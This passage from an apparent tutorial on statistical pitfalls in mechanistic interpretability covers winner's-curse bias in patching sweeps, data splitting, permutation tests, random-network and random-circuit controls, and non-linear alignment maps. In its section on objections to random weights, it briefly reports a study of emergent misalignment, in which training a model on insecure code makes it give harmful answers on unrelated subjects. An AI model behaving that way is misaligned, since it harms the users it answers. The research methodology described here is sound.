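| one head, 0.3 logits | 50 | the real one, in 32% of experiments | 0.45 when the real one wins |
| one head, 0.3 logits | 500 | the real one, almost always | 0.30 |
| one head, 2 logits | 50 | the real one, almost always | 2.00 |

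The bias is negligible when the top head's effect is much larger than the others', because that head would rank first with any sample of prompts. It is serious when the true effect is about as large as the largest effect that chance produces. With 50 prompts, a head with a true effect of 0.3 logits usually ranks below a head with no effect, and when it does rank first, its measured effect is 1.5 times its true effect.

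More prompts help more than a shorter list of candidates. Ten times as many prompts cut the spurious effect by a factor of √10, from 0.37 to 0.12. Moving from 144 heads to 36,864 neurons, which is 256 times as many candidates, would raise it only to 0.59 if each neuron's effect varied as much as a head's. The calculation also assumes that the heads' errors are independent. Correlated errors reduce the bias, because there are then fewer separate chances for luck. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, list the same influences for machine learning in general: the number of options tried, how correlated they are, the sample size, and the lead of the best option over the rest. The direction of the bias never changes. If mᵢ is the measured effect of option i, then

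E[max(m₁, …, m_K)] ≥ max(E[m₁], …, E[m_K])

so the best measured effect is, on average, at least as large as the best true effect.

The researcher may also have chosen the wrong head. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of business experiments, separates choosing the wrong option from overestimating the effect of the chosen one. Suppose a researcher chooses a head with no true effect because its measured effect is the highest, at 0.4 logits, while the best head has a true effect of 0.3. The estimate is 0.4 above the chosen head's true effect, but only 0.1 above the best head's. The difference between these errors, 0.3, is the regret, which is how much effect the researcher lost by choosing the wrong head. Splitting the data can remove the overestimate for the chosen head, but not the regret.

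### How this differs from brain imaging

Unlike a scanner, whose readings vary slightly each time, a network gives the same output whenever it receives the same prompt and the same patch, apart from rounding. The 0.37 in the example above therefore correctly describes what happened on those 50 prompts. It becomes an error when the researcher presents it as the head's effect on the task in general, because a different head would have scored highest on a different 50 prompts.

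New prompts are also easy to produce. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100,000 sentences generated from templates, whereas a brain-imaging laboratory would have to recruit more people. In a small model, retesting the top-scoring head from a sweep on thousands of new prompts takes very little compute, so there is little excuse for reporting its score from the sweep instead.

But prompts from one template are not independent samples of a task. Suppose the researcher writes ten templates and fills each with 50 different pairs of names. If a quarter of the variance in a head's effect comes from the template, the standard error of the average is

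√(0.25/10 + 0.75/500) = 0.16 logits

That is larger than the 0.14 from 50 independent prompts, even with 500 prompts. The best of 144 useless heads would then appear to have an effect of about 0.43 logits. Testing new names in the old templates would not reveal the problem, because the chance effect comes from the templates. The researcher has to hold out whole templates, just as brain-imaging researchers may have to hold out whole people.

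Steering experiments with free text also have ordinary noise. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the judge adds errors. The datasets are also small. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses 50 validation and 50 test questions for multiple choice and 32 of each for free text, matching earlier work. If each answer counts as right or wrong and the success rate is near one half, the standard error is 0.07 with 50 questions and 0.09 with 32.

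### Separate data for building, choosing and testing

The simplest remedy is a three-way split.

1. On the construction set, the researcher builds the steering vector.
2. On the selection set, the researcher tries layers, coefficients and signs, settles the metric and the judge's prompt, and freezes one operating point.
3. On the test set, the researcher runs the frozen intervention and its controls once, and reports the result whatever it is.

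If a researcher sees a disappointing test result, changes the layer and tests again on the same data, the test set has become a second selection set. A patching study has no vector to build, so it needs only a selection set and a test set.

The selection data need not closely resemble the test data. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chose its steering strengths on 30 synthetic conflicts between system and user instructions, then tested on two existing benchmarks. With so few examples it might have chosen poorly, but that would only make the result look worse.

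Ye and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much a split matters in practice. Their main results use the best score from a search over layers and strengths, measured on the evaluation questions. As a check, they divided the questions into validation and test sets five times, chose the settings on the validation questions only, and measured the results on the test questions. The advantage of their best source of activations over a common one fell from 0.27 in the main results to 0.25 in the check for Llama, from 0.45 to 0.41 for Qwen, and from 0.34 to 0.32 for Gemma, a drop of only 6–7%. Part of the bias cancels in this comparison because the search inflates both scores. Some of the drop may also come from choosing on fewer questions. Still, these effects are large, and selection barely distorts them, as in the last row of the worked example.

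Smaller effects need more protection, and AxBench shows why. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. (They had fixed the layers in advance.)

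Without that split, steering would have had an unfair advantage over the main alternative, which was asking for the concept in the prompt. A prompt has no strength to tune, so prompting would have had one attempt and steering the best of 14. Suppose the grades on single instructions have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five grades then has a standard error of 0.22, and the best of 14 equally good strengths would score 0.38 too high on average if their errors were independent. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar answers. The average scores were 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for steering with a difference in means, and 0.165 for steering with sparse-autoencoder features, so even a fraction of 0.38 could be as large as the 0.074 gap between the two steering methods. Averaging over 500 concepts would not have removed the bias, because it has the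 same sign for each concept.

Five instructions are too few to choose reliably among 14 strengths, so some choices will be wrong, and the scores probably understate what each method could do at its best strength. The same judge also grades both halves, so any quirk of the judge that raises a method's score during selection also raises it in the test.

### When prompts are scarce

A three-way split wastes data when each example takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to write or grade it. Nested cross-validation avoids this by adding an inner loop to ordinary cross-validation. In each round of the outer loop, the researcher sets aside one part of the data for testing, then builds the vector and searches for the best operating point on the rest, usually by cross-validating within it. The selected layer may differ between rounds, so the average of the test results describes the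 procedure for making a vector rather than any single vector.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias that arises without the outer loop. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They then tuned two types of classifier by ordinary cross-validation. The best setting's cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one type and in 38% for the other. With the outer loop, the estimates came close to the true error.

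The drawback is that each round repeats the whole search, which takes a lot of computation. Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid most of this by resampling stored scores. Their method suits patching well because a sweep already produces a table of scores with one row per prompt and one column per head. If the table has 50 rows, the researcher draws 50 at random with replacement, picks the head with the highest average in the drawn rows, and records that head's average in the rows not drawn, usually about 18. Averaging these results over a few hundred repetitions estimates the effect of a head chosen this way, without running the model again. In steering, the researcher can reuse stored scores only if the vector was built from other examples. Otherwise, each repetition has to rebuild the vector.

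### Testing the largest effect

All of these methods estimate the size of an effect. To test whether the best head has any effect at all, a researcher can use the maximum-statistic permutation test from brain imaging on all the data. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the sign-flipping version for a single group step by step, and that version applies directly if prompts replace people.

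1. Compute the average effect of every head over all prompts.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of every attention head's effect on that prompt.
3. Recompute the averages and record the largest.
4. Repeat, say, 999 times, and use the recorded maxima as the null draws in each head's Monte Carlo p-value.

Flipping a whole row at once matters because it preserves the dependence between heads. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, which uses the same test on brain scans, permutes complete images to preserve the dependence between locations. The recorded maxima also give one threshold for the whole map, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* points out. In the worked example with 50 prompts, that threshold is about 0.48 logits at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction gives nearly the same figure there, but only the permutation threshold falls when heads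 have correlated effects.

The test has two weaknesses in this setting. First, patching can violate the assumption of symmetry around zero, because damage to a corrupted run also raises the recovery score. A significant result then shows only that the patch had some effect. Second, a network's outputs contain no measurement noise, so nearly every head has a tiny average effect that will become significant with enough prompts. The size of the effect matters more than its significance, and the winning head's measured effect is still inflated even if it passes the test.

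### Correcting the winner's estimate

Statisticians have also developed corrections that shrink a selected estimate without new data. A common form, which Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, take as their starting point, pulls each measured effect towards the average of all true effects. If that average is zero, s is the standard error and τ is the variance of the true effects across heads, then

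corrected effect = measured effect × τ / (τ + s²)

Suppose true effects vary between heads with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, so τ² is 0.01. With 50 prompts, s² is 0.02, and a measured effect of 0.37 shrinks to 0.12. With 500 prompts, s² is 0.002, and the correction removes only a sixth of the measured effect.

The formula fails for the heads that researchers care about most, because its assumed spread of 0.1 does not allow for a few heads with very large effects. With 50 prompts, it would shrink a measured effect of 2 logits to 0.67, although chance could hardly produce an effect of that size. Mudd and colleagues give each estimate its own shrinkage factor, so that outliers can shrink less. They tested this on 167 online experiments at Meta that had later been repeated. Their method cut the average error by 21% compared with taking the results at face value, while the simple formula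 cut it by 12%.

No correction is best in every case. When Berman and colleagues compared several in simulations, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the options differed greatly, and cross-fitting was best when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses an option on one part of the data, estimates its effect on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the two estimates. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies. For most patching experiments, testing the chosen option on new prompts is easier and more convincing.

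### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit search selects among thousands of connections between components at once, so chance variation in the sample can affect which connections end up in the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first patched the connections of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

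They then ran the complete search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 20 connections each means sharing about 14. The average was higher for circuits from newly generated datasets (0.79) and from paraphrased prompts (0.80). A resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, so 0.56 may understate the overlap between circuits that two teams would find with full-sized samples.

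Analysis choices mattered even more. In one Llama model, on a task about which year comes later, two versions of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, yet each circuit's predictions differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs. Overlaps were also often low on the name-completion task, but there the circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs. Those were poor circuits, so their instability is less surprising. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets to be called stable, and their own average is well below that.

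However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. They set the search threshold on a separate mixture of tokens to avoid tuning it to any one group. The circuits differed even between repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections found across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When they deliberately trained small models to use two different mechanisms, their tests detected the difference.

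On this evidence, one search can support the claim that some small set of connections is enough for the task, provided the circuit passes when tested on new prompts, but not the claim that a particular connection belongs to the mechanism. To identify the connections that do, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search on fresh samples and keeping those that most runs select.

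## Would the same method find a mechanism in a random network?

Testing on new prompts guards against chance results, but not against a method that would report a mechanism in any network. Such a method could give consistent results on every new set of prompts and still show nothing about what the network has learned. One way to check for this is to run the method on a random network, which has learned nothing.

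*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the salmon scan, turns this idea into a statistical test with four steps.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B null networks, for example by replacing the trained weights with random ones.
3. Apply the whole method to each null network, including any search or training, and record the same score.
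4. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value, using the null networks' scores as the null draws.

The third step has to check whether the method finds a different circuit in the random networks that scores as well as the trained network's circuit. Testing only the trained network's circuit there isn't enough, because it will fail in a network with different weights.

### Three experiments with probes

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Each experiment used 100 null networks.

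The first tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, represents sentiment. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative, using 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the randomly reinitialised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. A random network can do well because it still gives each word its own fixed vector. The probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

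The second experiment used probes to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech. The middle layers still beat the random networks, but the other layers did not, and the effects were much smaller than they had looked against a baseline of always guessing the most common label. The comparison measures only what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. A word's identity often reveals its part of speech, and that identity survives a pass through random layers.

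In the third, the researchers used a linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. R² (the share of variance explained) was about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and still about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. A slight improvement can be that many standard deviations if the 100 random networks all scored almost the same. Much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, so only the increase can be attributed to the later layers.

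### Choosing what to destroy

The researchers would have missed the problem if they had shuffled the sentiment labels instead of the weights. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores about 50% on held-out sentences, so every layer of BERT would have passed this control. The table shows how the question being tested depends on the choice of null.

| Null | What it preserves | Question it answers |
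|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | the architecture and the division into tokens | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Reinitialised layers, embeddings kept | what the embeddings learned | Did the later layers add anything? |
| Random rotation of the activations | distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on the particular directions the network uses? |
| Shuffled labels | the trained network and its activations | Could the method fit arbitrary labels equally well? |
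| Partly trained checkpoints | the architecture and some of the learning | Does the score rise when the ability appears? |

Some combinations of method and null are useless. If R is a rotation, x an activation and w the weights of a linear probe, then

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so a probe trained on rotated activations can do exactly as well as one trained on the originals. The rotation null suits claims about particular directions, such as the claim that single neurons stand for concepts.

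These controls often take little compute. Rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no new language model, and the researcher can often reuse stored activations. Reinitialised networks need no training either, though the researcher has to repeat the method on each one.

### Interventions on untrained networks

Probes only read activations, so they may pick up information that the network never uses. Interventions seem to offer better evidence, but the kind of intervention matters. The Dead Salmons paper gives a toy example in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly when B is set to zero, and a circuit containing only B does the same when A is set to zero. The circuits are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring the smaller one. Comparing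 them with a random network wouldn't help us choose either, because both circuits are real.

Patching does distinguish the circuits. When A's value from a run with input 1 is patched into a run with input 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0, and only the circuit with both components correctly predicts the result of every such patch.

Researchers use the same idea to test whether a language model follows a proposed algorithm. In the name-completion task, an algorithm could record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then output the other name. Suppose the prompt names Mary, then John, and John is the giver. If the model follows this algorithm, patching in the giver's position from a sentence where the giver is named first should change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John".

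The variable need not sit in any single neuron, so the researcher looks for it with an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates:

1. Compute φ(h) for the activation h in each of the two sentences.
2. Copy some of the coordinates from the second sentence into the first.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the rest of the model run.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such patches after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The researcher trains φ to maximize this share, then measures it on sentences not used in training.

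In the usual version, φ is a rotation or something close to it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also tests reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations. On the name task, it uses Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but with a reversible network as φ, untrained models of all four sizes reached near-perfect accuracy. On a separate yes-or-no task, where guessing would give about 50%, a small untrained network reached more than 80%.

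The maps succeed because an untrained network's activations preserve the information in its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, so an activation still identifies the whole sentence. The later layers can also produce either answer if they receive a suitable activation. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the right answer from the original activation and give the later layers a new one that produces it. The experiment's success is then attributed to the network, although the map solved the task.

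Their main theorem makes this general. A perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer has activations that can produce each output;
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The experiments go further than the theorem in one respect, because the untrained models could not solve the task.

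The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from limited data. In one test, Sutter and colleagues tried to align a small trained network with an algorithm that stores a copy of its first input. With 1.28 million training examples, accuracy stayed near 50%. With only 1,000, accuracy on those examples exceeded 99%, which suggests that the map had memorised them.

### What restricting the map restores

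When the map is linear, accuracy again differs between trained and untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to learn the name task around step 3,000, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. The most flexible map was near-perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, so its accuracy could not be used to tell when the model had learned the task.

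But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and a linear map may miss a variable that is encoded non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps are not entirely safe either, since their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that even maps slightly more flexible than rotations can join unrelated directions into a convincing but spurious variable.

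Stricter held-out data can also restore the contrast between trained and untrained networks. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that the map had never seen, even the flexible map failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The flexible map had apparently learned how the random network encoded particular names, rather than a variable that applied to any name. Researchers therefore have to hold out names as well as prompt templates, along with anything else the method could memorise.

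Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to those arguments and accepts its conclusion that, in a minimal sense, the network does implement the algorithm. On this view, an implementation is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs, which the names experiment tests on a small scale.

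### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

The best-known precedent comes from image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model's answer. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights and found that some of these maps still looked plausible.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, have a similar problem. A common way to score them is to have a language model describe each feature, then check whether the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained and randomised Pythia models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The features in randomised models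 therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector. They mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

Other scores are better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that most of its supervised measures favoured the trained version of Pythia-1B, although one favoured the random version. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

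### Objections to random weights

Randomisation checks have flaws of their own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the saliency test, which randomises a classifier's layers from the output downwards and scores a map by how much it changes. A map of pure noise scores very well because two independent noise maps hardly resemble each other. But a faithful map shouldn't change completely. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, randomising the upper layers can't make the output depend on it. Many classifiers also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and in one such classifier the outputs before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated. Binder and colleagues also found that some methods that scored poorly on this check were better than competing methods at identifying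 the parts of the picture that affected the model's answer.

The noise problem does not affect the Dead Salmons test, which compares how well each explanation fits its own network. Noise would score badly on the trained network too. But incomplete randomisation does affect the test, because the residual stream carries the embeddings past the random layers, like a long skip connection. This probably helps explain why Pythia's place coordinates were still readable at the end. If a null leaves part of the claimed mechanism intact, a real finding may not score better than the null.

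Random weights can also damage a network too much for it to be a useful control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The study measured how closely the first training step points towards a change that makes harmful answers more likely. Nadaf decided against a comparison with random weights because gradients in such a network are larger by orders of magnitude, so the result would have reflected the numerical behaviour of a broken network. Heap and colleagues reduced a related problem by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.

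The p-value estimates how often a random network would score as high as the trained one. Training changes much more than the mechanism under study, so even with a well-matched random network, a significant result shows that training raised the score, not that it did so by creating that mechanism. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, therefore calls its random-weight models a matched reference and not a permutation null.

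### Why one null is not enough

The Dead Salmons paper asks researchers to report which null they used, because each one rules out a different alternative, and it does not treat full randomisation as the only correct choice. The null can decide whether an effect looks large or small. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how far the leading directions in one family of models overlap with those in another. The overlap was 0.698, against 0.025 after shuffling the words. A stricter null, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, gave an overlap of 0.636, only about 0.06 below the original figure.

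Nadaf's measurements show that a second null can reverse a conclusion. The table gives the cosine between each direction and the change that most favours harmful answers.

| Direction | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000003 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.019 |
| First training step on ordinary, harmless chat | 0.024 |
| First training step on insecure code with the answers mismatched to the prompts | 0.032 |

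Compared with a random direction, insecure code looks thousands of times more harmful. But harmless chat and a scrambled version of the same code both score higher than the insecure code. Nadaf instead bases the claim on a narrower comparison with the same code presented as teaching material, which had a cosine only 0.0014 lower. A researcher who tried all these controls and reported only the random direction would again be selecting on the outcome, this time by choosing the null. To prevent this, researchers should name their nulls before they see the results and report every comparison.

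## Does a patched component or circuit beat a random one of the same size?

Comparison with a random network can reveal whether a result depends on training, but not whether it depends on the particular heads a researcher chose. Testing the choice of heads requires comparisons within the trained network, such as removing other heads from the same layers. Every patching experiment already includes a comparison with the corrupted run. Recovery is measured from that run, so a patch scores above zero only if it restores something the run lacks.

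### What the corrupted run leaves in place

If the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the city, but the subject is still a famous European landmark. A head that carries only this shared information behaves almost identically in both runs, so patching it does little. In an influential 2022 study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues instead added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which destroys everything the name conveys. A patch can then score well by restoring the fact that the subject is a building, or by giving later layers normal input again.

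In 2023 Zhang and Nanda measured how much it matters whether activations are corrupted with noise or with matched prompts, using models that are now old. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that early-to-middle MLPs recall facts, but with matched prompts the peak hardly stood out. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

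Zhang and Nanda also repeated the search for Wang and colleagues' name-completion heads. They started with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. When they scored the results by logit difference, both methods found one of the three main heads that write the answer, but only noise found one of the two heads that detect a repeated name. When they scored by probability, noise also made another head, in the first layer, look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. That head normally attends to the name's first mention, and it largely stopped doing so under noise. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism being studied, and recommended matched prompts, like the version with "Mary", instead.

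The researcher's choice of what to change in a matched prompt also affects which components patching can find. After the swap from "John" to "Mary", one name still occurs twice. A head that signals only that some name is repeated would behave the same in both runs, so patching could not reveal it. Using three different names instead would remove the repetition and expose such a head, but it would also change every name in the sentence.

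### Copying from an unrelated prompt

A patch from the clean run both removes the head's information about the wrong answer and supplies information about the right one. An unrelated-donor control separates these effects by copying the same head's activation from a prompt that lacks the relevant information. For name completion, the donor could be "When Sarah and Jamie went to the store, April gave an apple to", which mentions neither Mary nor John and repeats no name.

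As in the Eiffel Tower example, a patch that only makes the two answers equally likely still scores well. Here it scores about 0.5, because the corrupted run swaps the roles of the two names. A recovery of 0.7 from the clean donor is therefore hard to interpret without the unrelated donor's score. If the unrelated donor scored 0.5, only 0.2 of the recovery would depend on what the clean prompt contained, compared with 0.65 if it scored 0.05.

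The donor should still have the same sentence structure as the other prompts. Otherwise its activation may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to names, and by an amount that varies between donors. Averaging over several donors makes the control less dependent on any one of them.

### Random heads from the same layers

To test whether the chosen heads matter more than others, a researcher can remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because some layers affect the output much more than others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) applied this control to models of several sizes.

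The clearest case came from a small model trained to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in the first layer cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer left it at 85%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer gave 13%, so the chosen four accounted for almost the whole effect. They were also fairly specific to the task, since removing them barely affected the model's prediction of ordinary text, while removing all 16 made it collapse.

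In larger models, Xu tested induction, the ability to continue a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B". In a model with 124 million parameters, removing six selected heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads cut it to 10.6%. Removing random heads therefore produced about a third of the drop that removing the selected heads did. In OLMoE, a larger model, removing four selected heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to zero, and removing four random ones cut it to 1.3%. Xu's explanation is that those layers contain many other heads involved in similar work.

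All of these controls used a single random draw. Xu later checked how typical such a draw is, using a looser circuit definition that includes more heads. The table gives accuracy after removing random heads.

| Model | Nothing removed | Original draw | Mean of eight more draws | Range of those eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
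| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

In OLMo 1B, the original random draw was typical. In Pythia 1B, removing 11 random heads had apparently made the model nine times as accurate, and Xu could not find a consistent reason. Another draw gave 0.65%. On its own, that result would have suggested that almost any 11 heads in those layers were essential.

Removing the 11 selected heads from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy to zero, below all nine random draws. This is encouraging, but nine draws cannot give a p-value below 1/10. Xu considers one draw adequate when its effect is small and in the expected direction, but a researcher with one draw can't tell whether it resembles OLMo's or Pythia's, and further draws need no new training. More draws would not fix the other weakness of the OLMo result, where an accuracy of 1% means 20 correct answers in 2,000.

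### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of comparison to complete circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They began with three strict tests of whether a circuit behaves as an ideal one would.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The hypothesis is |P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1.
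- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model, which the researchers check with a permutation test.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record the change in score. Repeating this shows how much a presumably useless connection matters, and each real connection should matter more than 90% of these.

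They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain and serve as positive controls. Two came from small trained transformers, one for induction and one for completing the documentation of a Python function. The other two were the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit in the same model for choosing a year later than a given year.

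| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail |

(The main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but the appendix says that it failed and that fewer than half of its connections stood out.)

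The name-completion circuit outscored the full model on only 24% of sentences. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that it keeps 87% of the average logit difference, because the equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit can therefore fail by being slightly worse on every sentence, or pass despite large errors in both directions. The tests also take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so passing only means there wasn't enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, and a small dataset makes passing easier.

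A circuit that fails a strict test may still be better than a random one, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had the required number of connections. The null hypothesis was that the real circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of such circuits. To reject it at the 5% level, the real circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

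The name-completion circuit passed the test easily, as it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size will usually still lack some connection that the task needs, so the result is weaker than it sounds. About 20% of the name-completion circuit's connections and about half of the later-year circuit's could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

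For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random connections outside it. But in both GPT-2 small circuits, replacing activations throughout the model with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Replacing everything reproduces the corrupted run, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two runs, which never happens in normal processing. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

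Later work also uses random circuits of matched size. *MechRL* (2026) includes them to check that the choice of connections matters, not just their number. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) found circuits for two tasks in six models, and all 12 beat random ones. On name completion, the advantage ranged from 1.2 times the random score in a Gemma model to 7.2 times in a Llama model, and in a Qwen model the random score was not positive. However, the Llama circuit contained 371 of the model's 528 components, so it is not a small part of the network.

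A random circuit is also easy to beat. The method in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) removes connections in many stages and retrains the model along the way, so that a few connections end up carrying the behaviour. With 16 connections or fewer, its circuits kept 96.5% accuracy, against 0.1% for random selections of the same size and 45% for a five-stage version of the method. Above 200 connections, the five-stage version did as well as the full one. Random selections failed at every size, so only the comparison with the five-stage version showed where the extra stages helped.

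Some circuits perform poorly even before they are compared with random ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find 59 circuits, each with 5% of the model's connections. Seventeen had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than a fully ablated model.

### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

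All these comparisons assume that a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured behaviour on 100 new prompts by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the later-year task, a correct answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

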